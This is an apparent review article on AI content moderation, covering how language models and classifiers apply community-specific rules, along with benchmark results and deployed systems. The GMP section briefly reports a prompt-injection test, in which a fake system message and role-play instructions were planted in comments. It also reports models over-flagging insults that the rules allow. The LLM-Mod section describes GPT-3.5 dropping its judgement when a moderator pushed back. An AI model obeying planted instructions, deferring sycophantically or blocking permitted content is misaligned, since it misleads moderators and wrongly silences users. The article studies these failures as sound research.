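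The advantage over the pooled model is more convincing, at least in the two subreddits where the researchers also measured AUC. They chose the subreddits where the community experts had done best and worst, and set the share of removed comments in the test data at 5%. With Mistral experts and majority voting, the AUC was 0.90 in r/Overwatch and 0.71 in r/hillaryclinton, compared with 0.85 and 0.66 for the pooled model. Keeping the seven standards separate and combining them for each comment worked better than blending them during training.

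None of the 30 subreddits had an expert of its own, so these results test standards learned from seven other communities. In the Llama version, F1 ranged from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch. A forum for one candidate's supporters may remove political views that none of the seven source communities would remove. r/RoastMe would have a similar problem, because none of the seven exists for trading insults, and changing the experts' weights can't add a standard that all of them lack.

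### One model per type of violation

If many communities forbid the same kinds of behaviour, a designer could train a separate model to recognise each kind, such as incivility or spam. Each community would then use the models that match its rules.

*Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* tested this approach on NormVio, a dataset of about 20,000 removed comments and 32,000 comparison comments from 3,234 subreddits, collected around 2021. The researchers kept only removals where a moderator had cited a rule and sorted the rules into nine types. Incivility and hate speech made up just 55% of the removals. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool, missed 42% of all violations.

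The researchers trained a separate classifier for each type of violation. Some versions used only the comment, while others also used the earlier conversation or the subreddit's name. The best version had an F1 of 0.79 across all types. Adding the subreddit's name helped most consistently, and raised F1 for incivility by 8 points. Classifiers specialized by violation type therefore still needed information about the community.

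Part of this improvement came from learning how communities classify offences. With the name, the harassment classifier avoided 154 false alarms, 106 of them on comments that violated incivility rules. In r/classicwow, for example, harassment falls under the rule "Be civil and respectful", so moderators there record it as incivility. This distinction helps a model cite the right rule, but it makes little difference to a moderator who only wants to know whether to remove the comment.

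*MoMoE* also tests a version with five experts, one per type of violation. Their F1 scores varied less between subreddits than those of the community experts, ranging from 0.58 to 0.69 in the Llama version, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as steadier performance. But a system that flagged every comment would score 0.67 in every subreddit, so steady scores alone don't show that the experts can identify violations. The Llama type experts had an average recall of 0.80 but a precision of only 0.53, barely above the 0.50 that random flagging would achieve, so they would create a lot of unnecessary work for moderators.

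The violation types may be part of the problem. Because the removals came without reasons, Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-4o which rule each comment had broken, and its answers were right in 87% of the cases they checked. They then grouped the rules by hand, putting r/AskHistorians' ban on comments that consist only of jokes with r/politics' ban on spam, and r/anime's rule on sexual content with the rules on bad-faith arguments. An expert trained on such a group has to learn several kinds of violation at once, and it may apply one forum's ban on jokes to forums that welcome them.

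### From balanced tests to a live forum

In most of these experiments, about half of the test comments had been removed. In a live forum the share is closer to 5%, or about 50 violations in every 1,000 comments. At the average rates in *SLM-Mod*, the locally trained Mistral model would find 39 of those 50 but also flag about 210 of the other 950 comments, so roughly five out of six flags that moderators reviewed would be wrong. Command R+ would wrongly flag fewer than 30 comments but find only 11 violations.

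Moderators could reduce the false alarms by acting only on the model's most confident predictions, but they would miss more violations. Zhan and colleagues suggest using the small models to flag comments for human review, which fits these figures better than automatic removal does. They also ran tests in which removed comments made up 1%, 5% and 10% of the data, using r/ChangeMyView and r/AskReddit, where the local models had done best and worst. The average AUC was about 0.79 for Mistral and 0.69 for GPT-4o, so Mistral, the local model, still ranked comments better when violations were rare.

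The scores also depend on which comments the removed ones are compared with. Most comments that stay up are nowhere near breaking a rule, so they are easy to distinguish from removals. That helps explain how a model could match r/ChangeMyView's moderators 92% of the time, even though other moderators from the same forum disagreed with 26% of the original decisions in Koshy and colleagues' small test of reported comments. Moderators need the most help with contentious cases like those reported comments, and the 92% figure is weak evidence of how well the model handles them.

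The removals in *SLM-Mod*, *MoMoE* and Kim and colleagues' study all date from 2016 and 2017, and the training and test comments come from the same period. So none of these tests measured whether a per-community model stays accurate when moderators leave or members start arguing about something new. Retraining requires new removals, which are scarcest in small communities.

All these scores also measure agreement with the moderators' past decisions, even where those decisions were mistaken. When Zhan and colleagues examined their models' mistakes in r/ChangeMyView, they found comments about "deltas", the awards that users give to people who change their minds. Moderators had removed comments such as "!delta rip" but left up others that were nearly identical. The small models flagged the ones left up. The researchers judged that the models were right and the moderators had probably missed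 these comments, but the flags still count as errors in the accuracy figures.

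## Tests of models that are given a community's rules as text

A language model that is given a community's rules each time it judges a comment needs no past removals to train on, so it can moderate a subreddit that has never removed anything as easily as a busy one. This makes it the simplest way to apply local standards, if the written rules are enough for it to judge comments as the moderators would.

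### Policies written into the prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach of the same name. Instead of training a classifier on labelled posts, a company puts its guidelines directly into the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it answers. The company can then change a rule without retraining the model, and can use one model for every community by inserting that community's rulebook.

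OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that anyone can download, which takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a classification with its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating. The model is an open version of an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements about how policies apply.

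OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models received several policies at once and had to apply every one correctly to the same text. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2% for the internal tool. This standard is strict, since a model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 47% of such tests. The test used OpenAI's own data, so it doesn't show how well the model would apply a subreddit's rules.

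OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model can be too slow and costly to run on everything a platform publishes. Few communities have that many examples, so the cost is the more serious drawback for them.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, so users of the model don't have to write their own. A forum that adopted one would get both its rules and the model that interprets them from OpenAI.

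### How wording affects decisions

Palla and colleagues, who worked at Spotify, tested how much the wording of a policy matters. They used 2,115 playlist requests that a music platform's moderators had labelled under categories such as hate and self-harm. They rewrote the policy in several styles, keeping its meaning as close to the original as they could, and gave each version to GPT-4o-mini.

The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the wordiest version was the least accurate. A concise version and one with altered punctuation both had an accuracy of about 79%, but they led to different mistakes. A moderation team that changed its punctuation could therefore start removing different people's posts without seeing any change in accuracy.

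Stronger models may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt. *The Gray Area* tried 11 prompts on four openly available models and found that the choice affected the larger models less.

Palla and colleagues also worry that policy writers may come to prefer rules that a model can apply easily over rules that leave room for judgement, because language models handle clear, structured instructions best. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, apply this worry to volunteer communities, where moderators who stop applying rules themselves may lose the knowledge they need to revise them. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret to stop users from getting round it, and members could then no longer read the text that governs them. Neither paper measures how often these predictions come true.

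Neumann and colleagues also argue that a community's rules are only some of the instructions a model has to follow. Instructions from the company that built the model take priority, so a local rule that conflicts with them may have no effect.

### Rules that permit insults

A community like r/RoastMe needs a model that will leave up comments it would normally flag. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They asked more than 20 models to judge the same 2,000 texts under four invented rulebooks. Each rulebook listed what it forbade and allowed everything else. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults. The rules for esports live chat banned insults about gender and some kinds of hate and discrimination, but allowed ordinary trash talk.

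GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules, so about half of its flags in the esports chat were wrong. Dong and colleagues think safety training makes models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. If so, a model might remove the podcast insult from r/RoastMe no matter how clearly the moderators wrote that insults are welcome.

But some of the drop in precision may come from having fewer violations to find. General insults were the most common offence in the texts, so allowing them lowers precision even if the model judges just as well. Suppose a model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of everything else. Its precision is 0.84 if half of the texts break a rule, but 0.57 if only a fifth do. Moderators of a permissive community would face the extra false alarms whatever the cause, but better instructions would help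 only with the part of the drop that comes from the model's misjudgement.

The correct answers in this test also came mostly from other language models. Three of them labelled each text, and a person decided only when all three disagreed. If the three shared a reluctance to permit insults, it could have affected the labels too.

Users can also try to manipulate a model by writing instructions into a comment. Dong and colleagues tested this on one model, DeepSeek-v3.1. A fake system message reduced its F1 on the four rulebooks only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58. In a separate task, where the model had to name every offence in a text, role-play instructions reduced its F1 from 0.57 to 0.42.

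### PluRule: real rules from 1,989 subreddits

Kachwala and colleagues built PluRule to test whether models understand real communities, which invented rulebooks can't show. It contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules in 1,989 subreddits. The violations span nine languages, although most are in English.

The researchers paired each violation with a comment on the same post that had drawn no moderator action. When several comments qualified, they chose the one that shared the most preceding conversation with the violation. The model judges each comment separately, choosing from a list of all the subreddit's rules plus "No rules broken".

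Because of the pairing, always answering "No rules broken" scores 50%, whereas picking at random from a list of eight answers would score 12.5%. A model that scores near 50% is therefore more accurate than random guessing, but its overall accuracy is about the same as that of a system that never flags anything.

GPT-5.2 scored 57.7% at best, naming the right rule for 43.3% of the violations and passing 72.1% of the compliant comments. It scored 55.0% with only the comment and the rules, so the conversation, the original post and labels showing who wrote what together added 2.7 points. Letting the model reason for longer made no significant difference.

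Accuracy varied by type of rule. The table shows some of the 27 types. The number of test pairs for each comes from *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, a later study by Mazzoni and Failla that used almost the same test set.

| Type of rule | GPT-5.2's accuracy | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Civility | 69% | 467 |
| Self-promotion | 63% | 385 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 72 |
| Evidence required | 47% | 46 |
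| Relevance | 44% | 33 |
| Low effort | 43% | 21 |

Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models can enforce universal rules but not ones that depend on local context. The top and bottom of the table fit that conclusion, but the bottom rests on only 33 pairs. The margin of error on the relevance score there is about 12 points either way, so GPT-5.2's true score may not be below 50%. Hate speech is also hard to explain as a local concern. Across all rule types, the researchers found only a weak link between how widespread a type was and how accurately models applied it.

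### A missed accusation in Santa Monica

One of PluRule's cases comes from a December 2020 argument in r/santamonica about a lawsuit over a hotel's redevelopment. One member said that hotels bring customers to local businesses and raise tax revenue. Another replied, "You must work for Dell", then accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel and called him "a right wing a-hole".

The correct answer was the subreddit's rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 was given this rule but chose the more familiar one about respecting other redditors. Its reasoning focused on the insult and did not mention the accusation. But the insult was about Dell, who was not in the conversation, while the accusation was about the member who had defended the hotel.

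The model gave the right answer for a moderator who only wanted to know whether to remove the comment. The mistake would matter more if the model also wrote the removal notice, because the comment's author would be given the wrong reason. It would matter most if the comment had ended after "You must work for Dell", because the model might have left the accusation up when there was no rudeness to detect.

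### Old comments and new rules

PluRule pairs comments from before March 2023 with rules from November 2025, so a reasonable answer can be scored as wrong. For example, if a subreddit banned low-effort comments in 2024, a model that applied the ban to a one-word comment from 2021 would be following its instructions, but its answer would count as an error.

The problem probably affects compliant comments more than violations. The researchers kept a violation only if the moderator's explanation closely matched a current rule, so some version of that rule probably existed at the time. They had no such check for compliant comments. They compared 100 violation labels with their own judgements and found 96% correct, but they used the 2025 rules for that too, so the comparison could not reveal rules that had changed.

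GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the strongest models. Mazzoni and Failla's October 2026 study still used it as the reference point for general models, and neither study gives a score for a newer model. Current models may do better on PluRule, but these results can't show by how much.

### Why earlier studies reported better results

Older and weaker models seemed to do better than GPT-5.2. For each of 95 subreddits, *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 the subreddit's rules and asked whether it would remove each of 1,000 comments, half of which moderators had removed. Its median accuracy across subreddits was 64%. *LLM-Mod* (2024) tested the same model on 744 posts, and it allowed 92.3% of the acceptable ones.

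The difference becomes clearer when violations and acceptable content are shown separately.

| Study | Model | Violations caught | Acceptable content passed | Did the model have to name the right rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 39.8% | About 92% | No |
| *LLM-Mod* | GPT-3.5 | 43.1% | 92.3% | No |
| Kachwala and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 72.1% | Yes |

The 92% for Kumar and colleagues is calculated from their median precision and recall. GPT-3.5 did not catch a larger share of violations than GPT-5.2, even though it only had to answer yes or no. The older studies look better because their acceptable content was easier to recognise. For *LLM-Mod*, the researchers took acceptable posts from Reddit's "hot" listings, assuming that moderators would already have removed any popular post that broke a rule. Kumar and colleagues sampled comments that had stayed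 up in the same subreddit as the violations, but did not match them by discussion. In PluRule, a compliant comment often comes from the same argument as the violation, so a model can't rely on subject or tone to tell them apart.

The violations in *LLM-Mod* were also partly artificial, since the researchers wrote 47 of the 144 themselves and had ChatGPT draft another 61. GPT-3.5 did best when the wording made the violation obvious, as with a question in r/AskHistorians, which bans hypotheticals, about what Alexander the Great would have conquered next if he had lived longer. It missed a post in r/ChangeMyView that broke the rules because its author did not hold the opinion under discussion. Its judgments were also easy to change. When the researchers, playing a moderator, told it that a pun on "straight" and "gay" was not discriminatory, it withdrew its objection. A moderator who uses such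 a model for a second opinion may therefore only get their own opinion repeated.

Kumar and colleagues also found large differences between communities. GPT-3.5 caught 68% of removals in r/movies but 11% in r/askscience. They report 38.5% accuracy for r/askscience, which is worse than chance. However, their precision and recall figures imply an accuracy of about 55% on evenly divided data, so the 11% recall is the more dependable finding.

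Adding Reddiquette, Reddit's site-wide advice on good behaviour, to the community's own rules in three subreddits changed GPT-3.5's accuracy by no more than one point. The model may already have learned such general standards in training. In r/askscience, at least, it lacked something that neither set of rules supplied.

### ModQ: a small model trained to choose rules

In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models to match comments to rules. Their system, ModQ, receives a comment and the community's full list of rules, and identifies which rule the comment breaks, if any. One version marks the relevant passage in the list. The other scores the comment against each rule and picks the one with the highest score. ModQ learns from many communities' decisions, as a pooled model does, but it can apply a new set of rules without retraining.

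When training the version that marks a passage, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules and sometimes left one out. Otherwise the model might have learned that rule 3 was usually the answer, without using the text of the rules.

The researchers tested ModQ on Reddit data and on Lemmy, a network of independently run servers that host Reddit-like communities. Lemmy publishes its moderation logs, and the researchers could recover each community's description, including its rules, as it stood when a moderator removed a comment, which avoids PluRule's mismatch in dates. They collected 19,016 removed comments and 21,518 that stayed up, from 413 communities.

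On Lemmy, the better version of ModQ separated removed comments from the rest with an F1 of about 0.87. This result is not comparable with the PluRule results because the comments that stayed up were a random sample from the same communities rather than close matches from the same discussions. The scores by type of rule also counted a prediction as correct if it fell in the right category, such as incivility, even if the model chose the wrong rule within it. Much of the task could be done without understanding the rules, since a simple method based on word frequency, trained separately for each community, scored 0.80 on incivility, compared with 0.87 for ModQ.

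In the more important test, the researchers evaluated ModQ on 20 randomly chosen communities, and separately on 20 rules, that it had not encountered. Every system did worse on these, but ModQ stayed ahead of two earlier systems in nearly all categories. A new community could therefore get some use from ModQ before its moderators had removed any comments, although 20 communities are too few to show which kinds would benefit. Samory and colleagues recommend using ModQ to suggest rules to moderators, not to remove comments by itself. A common error was to pass comments that moderators had removed, so moderators would still need other ways to find violations.

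### Adding precedents to the rules

Precedents can supply some of the conventions that written rules leave out. Mazzoni and Failla tested this idea with two models, Jev and Laya. Both accept ordinary text and return a choice from a list, with probabilities, instead of a written answer.

For each PluRule comment, the researchers searched past decisions from the same subreddit for the five comments closest in meaning. They gave the model these comments and the moderators' decisions on them as precedents. They kept the rules and the list of possible answers the same, so they could attribute any change in accuracy to the precedents.

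| Model and test | Accuracy with all rules | Accuracy with all rules and five precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, six large communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Jev, whole test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Laya, six large communities | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Laya, whole test set | 35.8% | 37.1% |

Across the six communities, which included r/ChangeMyView, r/excel and r/tipofmytongue, supplying precedents raised the share of violations for which Jev named the right rule from 37.1% to 62.3%. The share of compliant comments it passed hardly changed, so the gain did not come simply from flagging more comments. Laya improved little or did worse, which shows that precedents help only if the model can apply them.

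Jev's confidence scores were also informative. In the six communities, its confidence was at least 0.8 for 45% of its decisions, and 79.5% of those were right. Moderators could use such a score to decide which cases to check first, but an error rate of about one in five among confident decisions is too high for automatic removal.

The gain across the whole test set was smaller partly because many communities had no precedents. Mazzoni and Failla drew precedents only from PluRule's training data, which covers 861 of the 1,989 subreddits. The other 1,128 each supplied one test pair, and together they made up about 40% of all the pairs. If those pairs gained nothing, the average gain for the rest was closer to 9 points than 5.

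Quiet communities, which have too few removals to train their own model, may therefore also have too few to use as precedents. The shortage is probably less severe in practice, because moderators can use private records and removals they never explained publicly, and because five useful precedents are much easier to collect than thousands of training examples.

Precedents helped even more with a platform's own policy, raising Jev's exact accuracy from 29.4% to 51.6% on a test based on the 41 categories of Facebook's hate-speech rules. A company with a detailed platform-wide policy still needs past decisions to show a model what the policy means.

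### How a higher score can hide missed violations

Mazzoni and Failla shortened the prompts to suit both models. With these prompts, Jev scored highest on the whole test set, at 58.3%, when it received precedents but no written rules. This might seem to show that the rules did more harm than good. The table shows what the scores mean for 1,000 violations and 1,000 compliant comments.

| What Jev received | Violations matched to the right rule | Compliant comments passed | Accuracy |
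|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 353 | 614 | 48.4% |
| All rules and precedents | 439 | 632 | 53.6% |
| Precedents only | 265 | 900 | 58.3% |
| For comparison: always "No rules broken" | 0 | 1,000 | 50.0% |

With precedents only, Jev found the right rule for 26.5% of violations. It had a shorter list of possible answers, containing only the rules broken in the retrieved precedents and "No rules broken", so it could not choose the right rule if none of the precedents involved it. If a subreddit had no precedents, "No rules broken" was the only possible answer, which was correct for every compliant comment there.

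GPT-5.2's best score was almost the same, at 57.7%, but it found the right rule for 43.3% of violations. A moderation team that compared only the accuracy figures would have no reason to expect such different results. If the team mainly wanted help finding violations, the version of Jev that scored 53.6% would serve it better than the one that scored 58.3%.

### Similar and random examples

Other studies have found that examples help much less. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, two or four randomly chosen examples made little difference to GPT-4o. In *GMP*, two examples raised the average F1 under the invented rulebooks by only 0.03.

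A likely reason is that a random example is seldom relevant to the comment under review. Moderators remove comments for many reasons, so two examples from r/santamonica might show a removed advertisement and an acceptable remark about parking. They would show the model what an answer looks like, but not how moderators treat accusations of bias. A search for similar comments might instead address the point GPT-5.2 missed by finding a comment that moderators had removed under the shill rule for claiming that someone worked for a developer.

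Mazzoni and Failla cite earlier research in which similar examples outperformed random ones, which supports this explanation. But the moderation studies used different models, tasks and numbers of examples. A direct test would compare random and similar precedents using the same model, subreddit and rules.

If moderators made inconsistent or unfair decisions in the past, the search can retrieve them as precedents and the model can repeat them, a problem that written rules seemed to avoid. The source of a bad decision is easier to find than in a trained model, though, because moderators can read the five precedents and remove any they no longer agree with.

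## Systems in use and who sets their rules

The same researchers choose the rules, the model and the answers that count as correct in an experiment, but on a working platform different people make those choices, and someone else may be able to reverse the resulting decision.

| System | Who writes the rule | Who or what applies it | Who can overrule a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's AutoModerator | A subreddit's moderators | A program that matches patterns | The same moderators, or Reddit |
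| Reddit's Rules Hub | A subreddit's moderators | A language model that Reddit supplies | The same moderators, or Reddit |
| Wikipedia's edit-scoring models | Editors of each language edition | Editors and their bots, guided by a score | Other editors |
| Mastodon | Each server's administrator | The administrator and any moderators | The administrator |
| Bluesky's labelling services | Whoever runs the service | The same people, or their software | Each user, by ignoring the label |
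| Facebook and Instagram | Meta | Increasingly, Meta's AI systems | Meta's reviewers, or the Oversight Board in a few cases |

### AutoModerator's patterns

AutoModerator began as one moderator's own bot, and Reddit later built it into the site. A subreddit's moderators write the bot's instructions in a settings file, pairing each condition with an action. One instruction might remove every post in r/AskReddit whose title doesn't end with a question mark. Another might hold back comments from accounts less than three days old.

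A program that checks the last character of a title makes almost no mistakes, because there is nothing to interpret. Mistakes are more common when moderators want to stop something like rudeness, because they have to turn the idea into a list of words. These mistakes help explain why most disputes in the moderation logs studied in *The Gray Area* involved a human correcting a bot.

Shagun Jhaver, Iris Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 moderators for *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019). Writing good patterns for automated removals took technical skill that many moderators lacked, so a few people on each team tended to control the settings. Moderators also had no easy way to check how a pattern was performing. They often learned of a mistake only when a user complained, so a faulty pattern stayed in place if the user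 never noticed the removal. Jhaver and colleagues recommended tools for auditing these automated decisions.

### Rules Hub

With Rules Hub, moderators no longer have to translate a rule into patterns. As Horne (2026) explains in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, a large language model judges whether a post or comment breaks the "intent" of a rule that the moderators wrote. Moderators also choose whether Rules Hub sends the content to their review queue, filters it, or removes it automatically. A wrong judgement takes up some of a moderator's time if the content only goes to the queue, but if the content is removed automatically, the author loses a legitimate post until someone notices the mistake and restores it.

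Reddit's Rules Hub lets moderators test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and read logs that show why the system acted. These features provide some of the auditing that Jhaver and colleagues found missing from AutoModerator. But Reddit has opened Rules Hub first to newly created subreddits, which have few older posts to test rules on.

Moderators from more than 700 communities had tested the tool by August 2026, and Reddit expected to release it more widely later in the year. Reddit said the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Those communities have the most past moderation decisions to test it against, so they could provide the best evidence of whether it works.

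Reddit does not appear to have published accuracy figures for Rules Hub. Neither Horne nor The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) gives an error rate. GPT-5.2's poor results on PluRule are weak evidence about Rules Hub, which may use a different model and different instructions. Hutchinson warns that false positives may increase as moderators judge fewer posts directly.

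It is also unclear how many rules the tool can handle. In *Reddit mods*, Scott quotes a moderator who found that it could enforce only two of a subreddit's eight rules, and a Reddit vice-president who conceded that it was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. The two-of-eight count comes from one person and doesn't measure how accurately the tool applies the rules it covers.

AutoModerator also enforces conditions unrelated to what a post says, such as a minimum karma score. In a statement that Hutchinson quotes, Reddit calls karma and account-age thresholds "invisible barriers" for new users, and it wants communities to rely on them less. A subreddit that values its threshold as a defence against spam may disagree. Reddit can discourage thresholds without forbidding them, because it decides what its moderation tools can do.

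According to The Next Web, Rules Hub and two other tools will eventually take over enforcement from AutoModerator, although Reddit promises not to change existing arrangements until it has shown, with moderators' help, that the replacements work. Reddit is also requiring outside apps to move to its Developer Platform and gradually restricting other access to its data. A subreddit that wanted to run its own model, like the per-community ones Zhan and colleagues trained, would then have to do so on Reddit's terms.

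Moderators therefore control the wording of a rule, while Reddit controls the model that interprets it and decides when to update it.

### Edit scores on Wikipedia

The editors of each language edition of Wikipedia write most of its rules, and almost anyone can undo another person's edit. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, provides models that help editors find edits worth undoing.

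The Wikimedia Foundation's scoring service, ORES, started in 2015. Aaron Halfaker and Stuart Geiger described it in 2020 in *ORES: Lowering Barriers with Participatory Machine Learning in Wikipedia*. ORES only scored edits. Editors and the people who built their tools decided what to do with the scores. To create a full model for an edition of Wikipedia, its volunteers labelled a sample of edits by whether each one was damaging and whether its author seemed to be acting in good faith. The second label distinguished vandals from newcomers who had broken a table by accident, so editors could block the vandals and help the newcomers.

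Local editors also caught errors that outsiders might have missed. Editors of Italian Wikipedia noticed that ORES was flagging harmless edits containing the word "ha". The developers had treated the word as laughter, a sign of informal writing, but in Italian it means "has".

The scores were misused despite good local labels. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer's program called PatruBOT used the scores to undo edits automatically. It undid so many good edits that other editors objected and had it stopped. A score high enough to flag an edit for review may be much too low to justify undoing it automatically.

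ORES required a lot of work from volunteers. A Wikipedia edition got its own model for detecting damaging edits only after enough people had finished the labelling, and many smaller editions never got one. Developers also had to maintain separate models and word lists for different languages. In 2023 the Wikimedia Foundation moved its models to a new hosting system and shifted its focus to shared "revert risk" models, which estimate the chance that editors will undo a change.

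Mykola Trokhymovych and colleagues presented one of these models the same year in *Fair Multilingual Vandalism Detection System for Wikipedia*. The model covers 47 languages and learns from edits that people have already undone, so no edition has to organise a labelling campaign. The researchers found it more accurate than ORES and less biased against certain groups of contributors. Another revert risk model works regardless of language, using signs such as changes to links and references, so the Foundation can offer it to every edition.

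The change gave small editions a model they would probably never have had, but it took away a local definition of damage. A revert resembles a removal label because it records that somebody undid an edit, but not whether the editor who made it meant well. Editors also revert each other in ordinary disagreements about content. Trokhymovych and colleagues filtered their training data to reduce this noise, but their model still pools data from many editions. An edition that never had its own labels loses little from pooling, while editors of a large edition who had labelled thousands of edits gave up more, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes on average.

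Communities have kept some control over how they use the scores. The Foundation has built a tool called Automoderator, unrelated to Reddit's similarly named program, that reverts edits with a high revert risk. Turkish Wikipedia was an early user in 2024. Each edition decides whether to adopt the tool and how cautious to make it, and editors can undo its reverts and report mistakes. A more cautious setting reduces wrongful reverts, but it doesn't teach the model how editions differ in the kinds of edits they accept.

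### The Universal Code of Conduct

Wikipedia's editions also share a minimum set of rules, the Universal Code of Conduct, which the Wikimedia Foundation's board approved in December 2020. The code forbids harassment, abuse of power and vandalism across all Wikimedia projects. Communities may add stricter or more specific rules as long as they keep the code's standards.

Croatian Wikipedia shows why editors might want such a minimum. An assessment the Foundation published in 2021 found that a group of administrators had controlled the edition for about ten years and used it to spread nationalist distortions of history. Editors who objected had little chance of winning a local dispute, because their opponents held the administrative powers. A model trained on that group's reverts would have learned to protect the distortions. The Code forbids systematically manipulating content to favour one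 point of view, which gives people outside an edition grounds to intervene.

Local volunteers still do most of the enforcement on Wikipedia. Editors elect a committee that helps interpret the minimum standards and handles cases where local enforcement has broken down. About three-quarters of voters in 2023 supported the guidelines behind this arrangement. Reddit's users have had no comparable vote on the Content Policy, which the company's employees write and enforce.

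### Rules on Mastodon servers

The administrator of a Mastodon server writes its rules and appoints any moderators, and no company can overrule them. The organisation that develops Mastodon asks for a few commitments from the servers it recommends to newcomers, including active moderation against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia. A server that breaks these commitments can lose its recommendation but can keep running the software.

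La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media*, collected the rules of Mastodon servers and tested whether language models could apply them. The servers had seven rules on average, each about 15 words long, and about 7% had none. Servers differed on sexual content, with some banning it and others allowing nudity, and on political speech, with some restricting extremist views and others leaning towards free speech.

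La Cava and Tagarelli tested six systems built on openly available language models on more than 50,000 English posts from hundreds of servers. The systems judged whether each post complied with the rules and suggested changes if it did not. The researchers conclude that the systems detected violations and adapted to different communities, and experts who reviewed the results found them reliable and useful.

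That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the systems would agree with a server's own moderators. The posts came from public timelines, so moderators had left most of them up or never seen them, and there were no removed posts for comparison. Most of the systems scored posts consistently with one another, but language models can share the same mistake. The researchers favoured posts with the most and the least engagement, which leaves out much of what an administrator would see on a normal day.

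To apply some of the rules of one server, hci.social, a model would need more information than the text of a post. The server forbids threats of violence, which a model can often recognise from a single message. It also forbids persistent, unwanted attempts to contact another member, particularly by someone with authority over them. A model given only this rule and the message "Are you free this week?" can't determine whether the message is the first or the twentieth, or whether it came from a friend or a supervisor.

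Openly available models suit Mastodon because an administrator can run one without sending members' posts to an outside company. The administrator then chooses both the rule and the model that interprets it, which Rules Hub does not allow. But someone has to pay for the computing and keep the system working, often on a volunteer's budget.

### Labels that Bluesky users choose

On Bluesky, anyone can set up a labelling service that marks posts or accounts, for example as spam, rude or containing spoilers. The people who run it define the labels and decide whether to apply them by hand or with a model. The labels affect only users who subscribe to the service, and each subscriber chooses whether a given label hides a post, covers it with a warning or does nothing.

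The podcast insult from r/RoastMe could therefore be visible to one Bluesky user and hidden from another in the same conversation. Neither the platform nor a group of moderators has to decide for both users whether it is offensive. The consent argument is unusually strong here, because a user who dislikes a service's decisions can stop using it without leaving friends or conversations behind.

Bluesky also runs its own moderation service, because hiding a post from subscribers does little for a person whose home address it reveals. Users of the official app can't switch this service off, and the company can remove posts and accounts itself. In Majumdar and colleagues' random sample, the company's system flagged nothing wrongly but missed most violations.

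Optional labels also work poorly for communities that need everyone to follow the same rule. If half the members of a debating forum hid rude comments and the other half replied to them, the arguments would continue, but some members would see only parts of them. r/ChangeMyView bans rudeness to change how people argue, so the ban has to apply to the whole forum.

### One set of rules at Meta

Meta writes one set of Community Standards for Facebook and Instagram. Volunteers who run a Facebook group can add their own rules, but they can't exempt the group from Meta's standards.

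Meta is handing more enforcement to AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would also cut its use of outside contractors for moderation. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), its employees write the policies, train the models and measure their performance. Before a model takes over, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires it to outperform the existing system. Meta therefore sets both the rules and the standard for judging whether a model applies them correctly.

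Unlike Reddit, Meta publishes an estimate of its wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That means roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook and one in twelve on Instagram was a mistake.

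In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other pieces of content, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. That could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces.

These figures measure removals against Meta's own rules. Members of a Facebook group might trade insults as r/RoastMe's do. If Meta removes one as bullying, the removal counts as correct if the insult broke the Community Standards, even if the group welcomed it. Meta says that its newer systems understand niche subcultures and local slang. This may help them recognise a joke, but it doesn't give the group any power over the rule.

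A company can also raise its precision by acting only on the clearest cases. Social Media Today notes that Meta claimed to be making fewer mistakes while its proactive enforcement fell markedly in one problem area, which may expose more people to harmful posts.

Meta addresses this partly by estimating prevalence, a measure of how much of what people view breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose over the same period, and Meta attributes that rise to world events. But Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the models that enforce the rules and the models that help measure prevalence miss the same violations, the figures won't include them.

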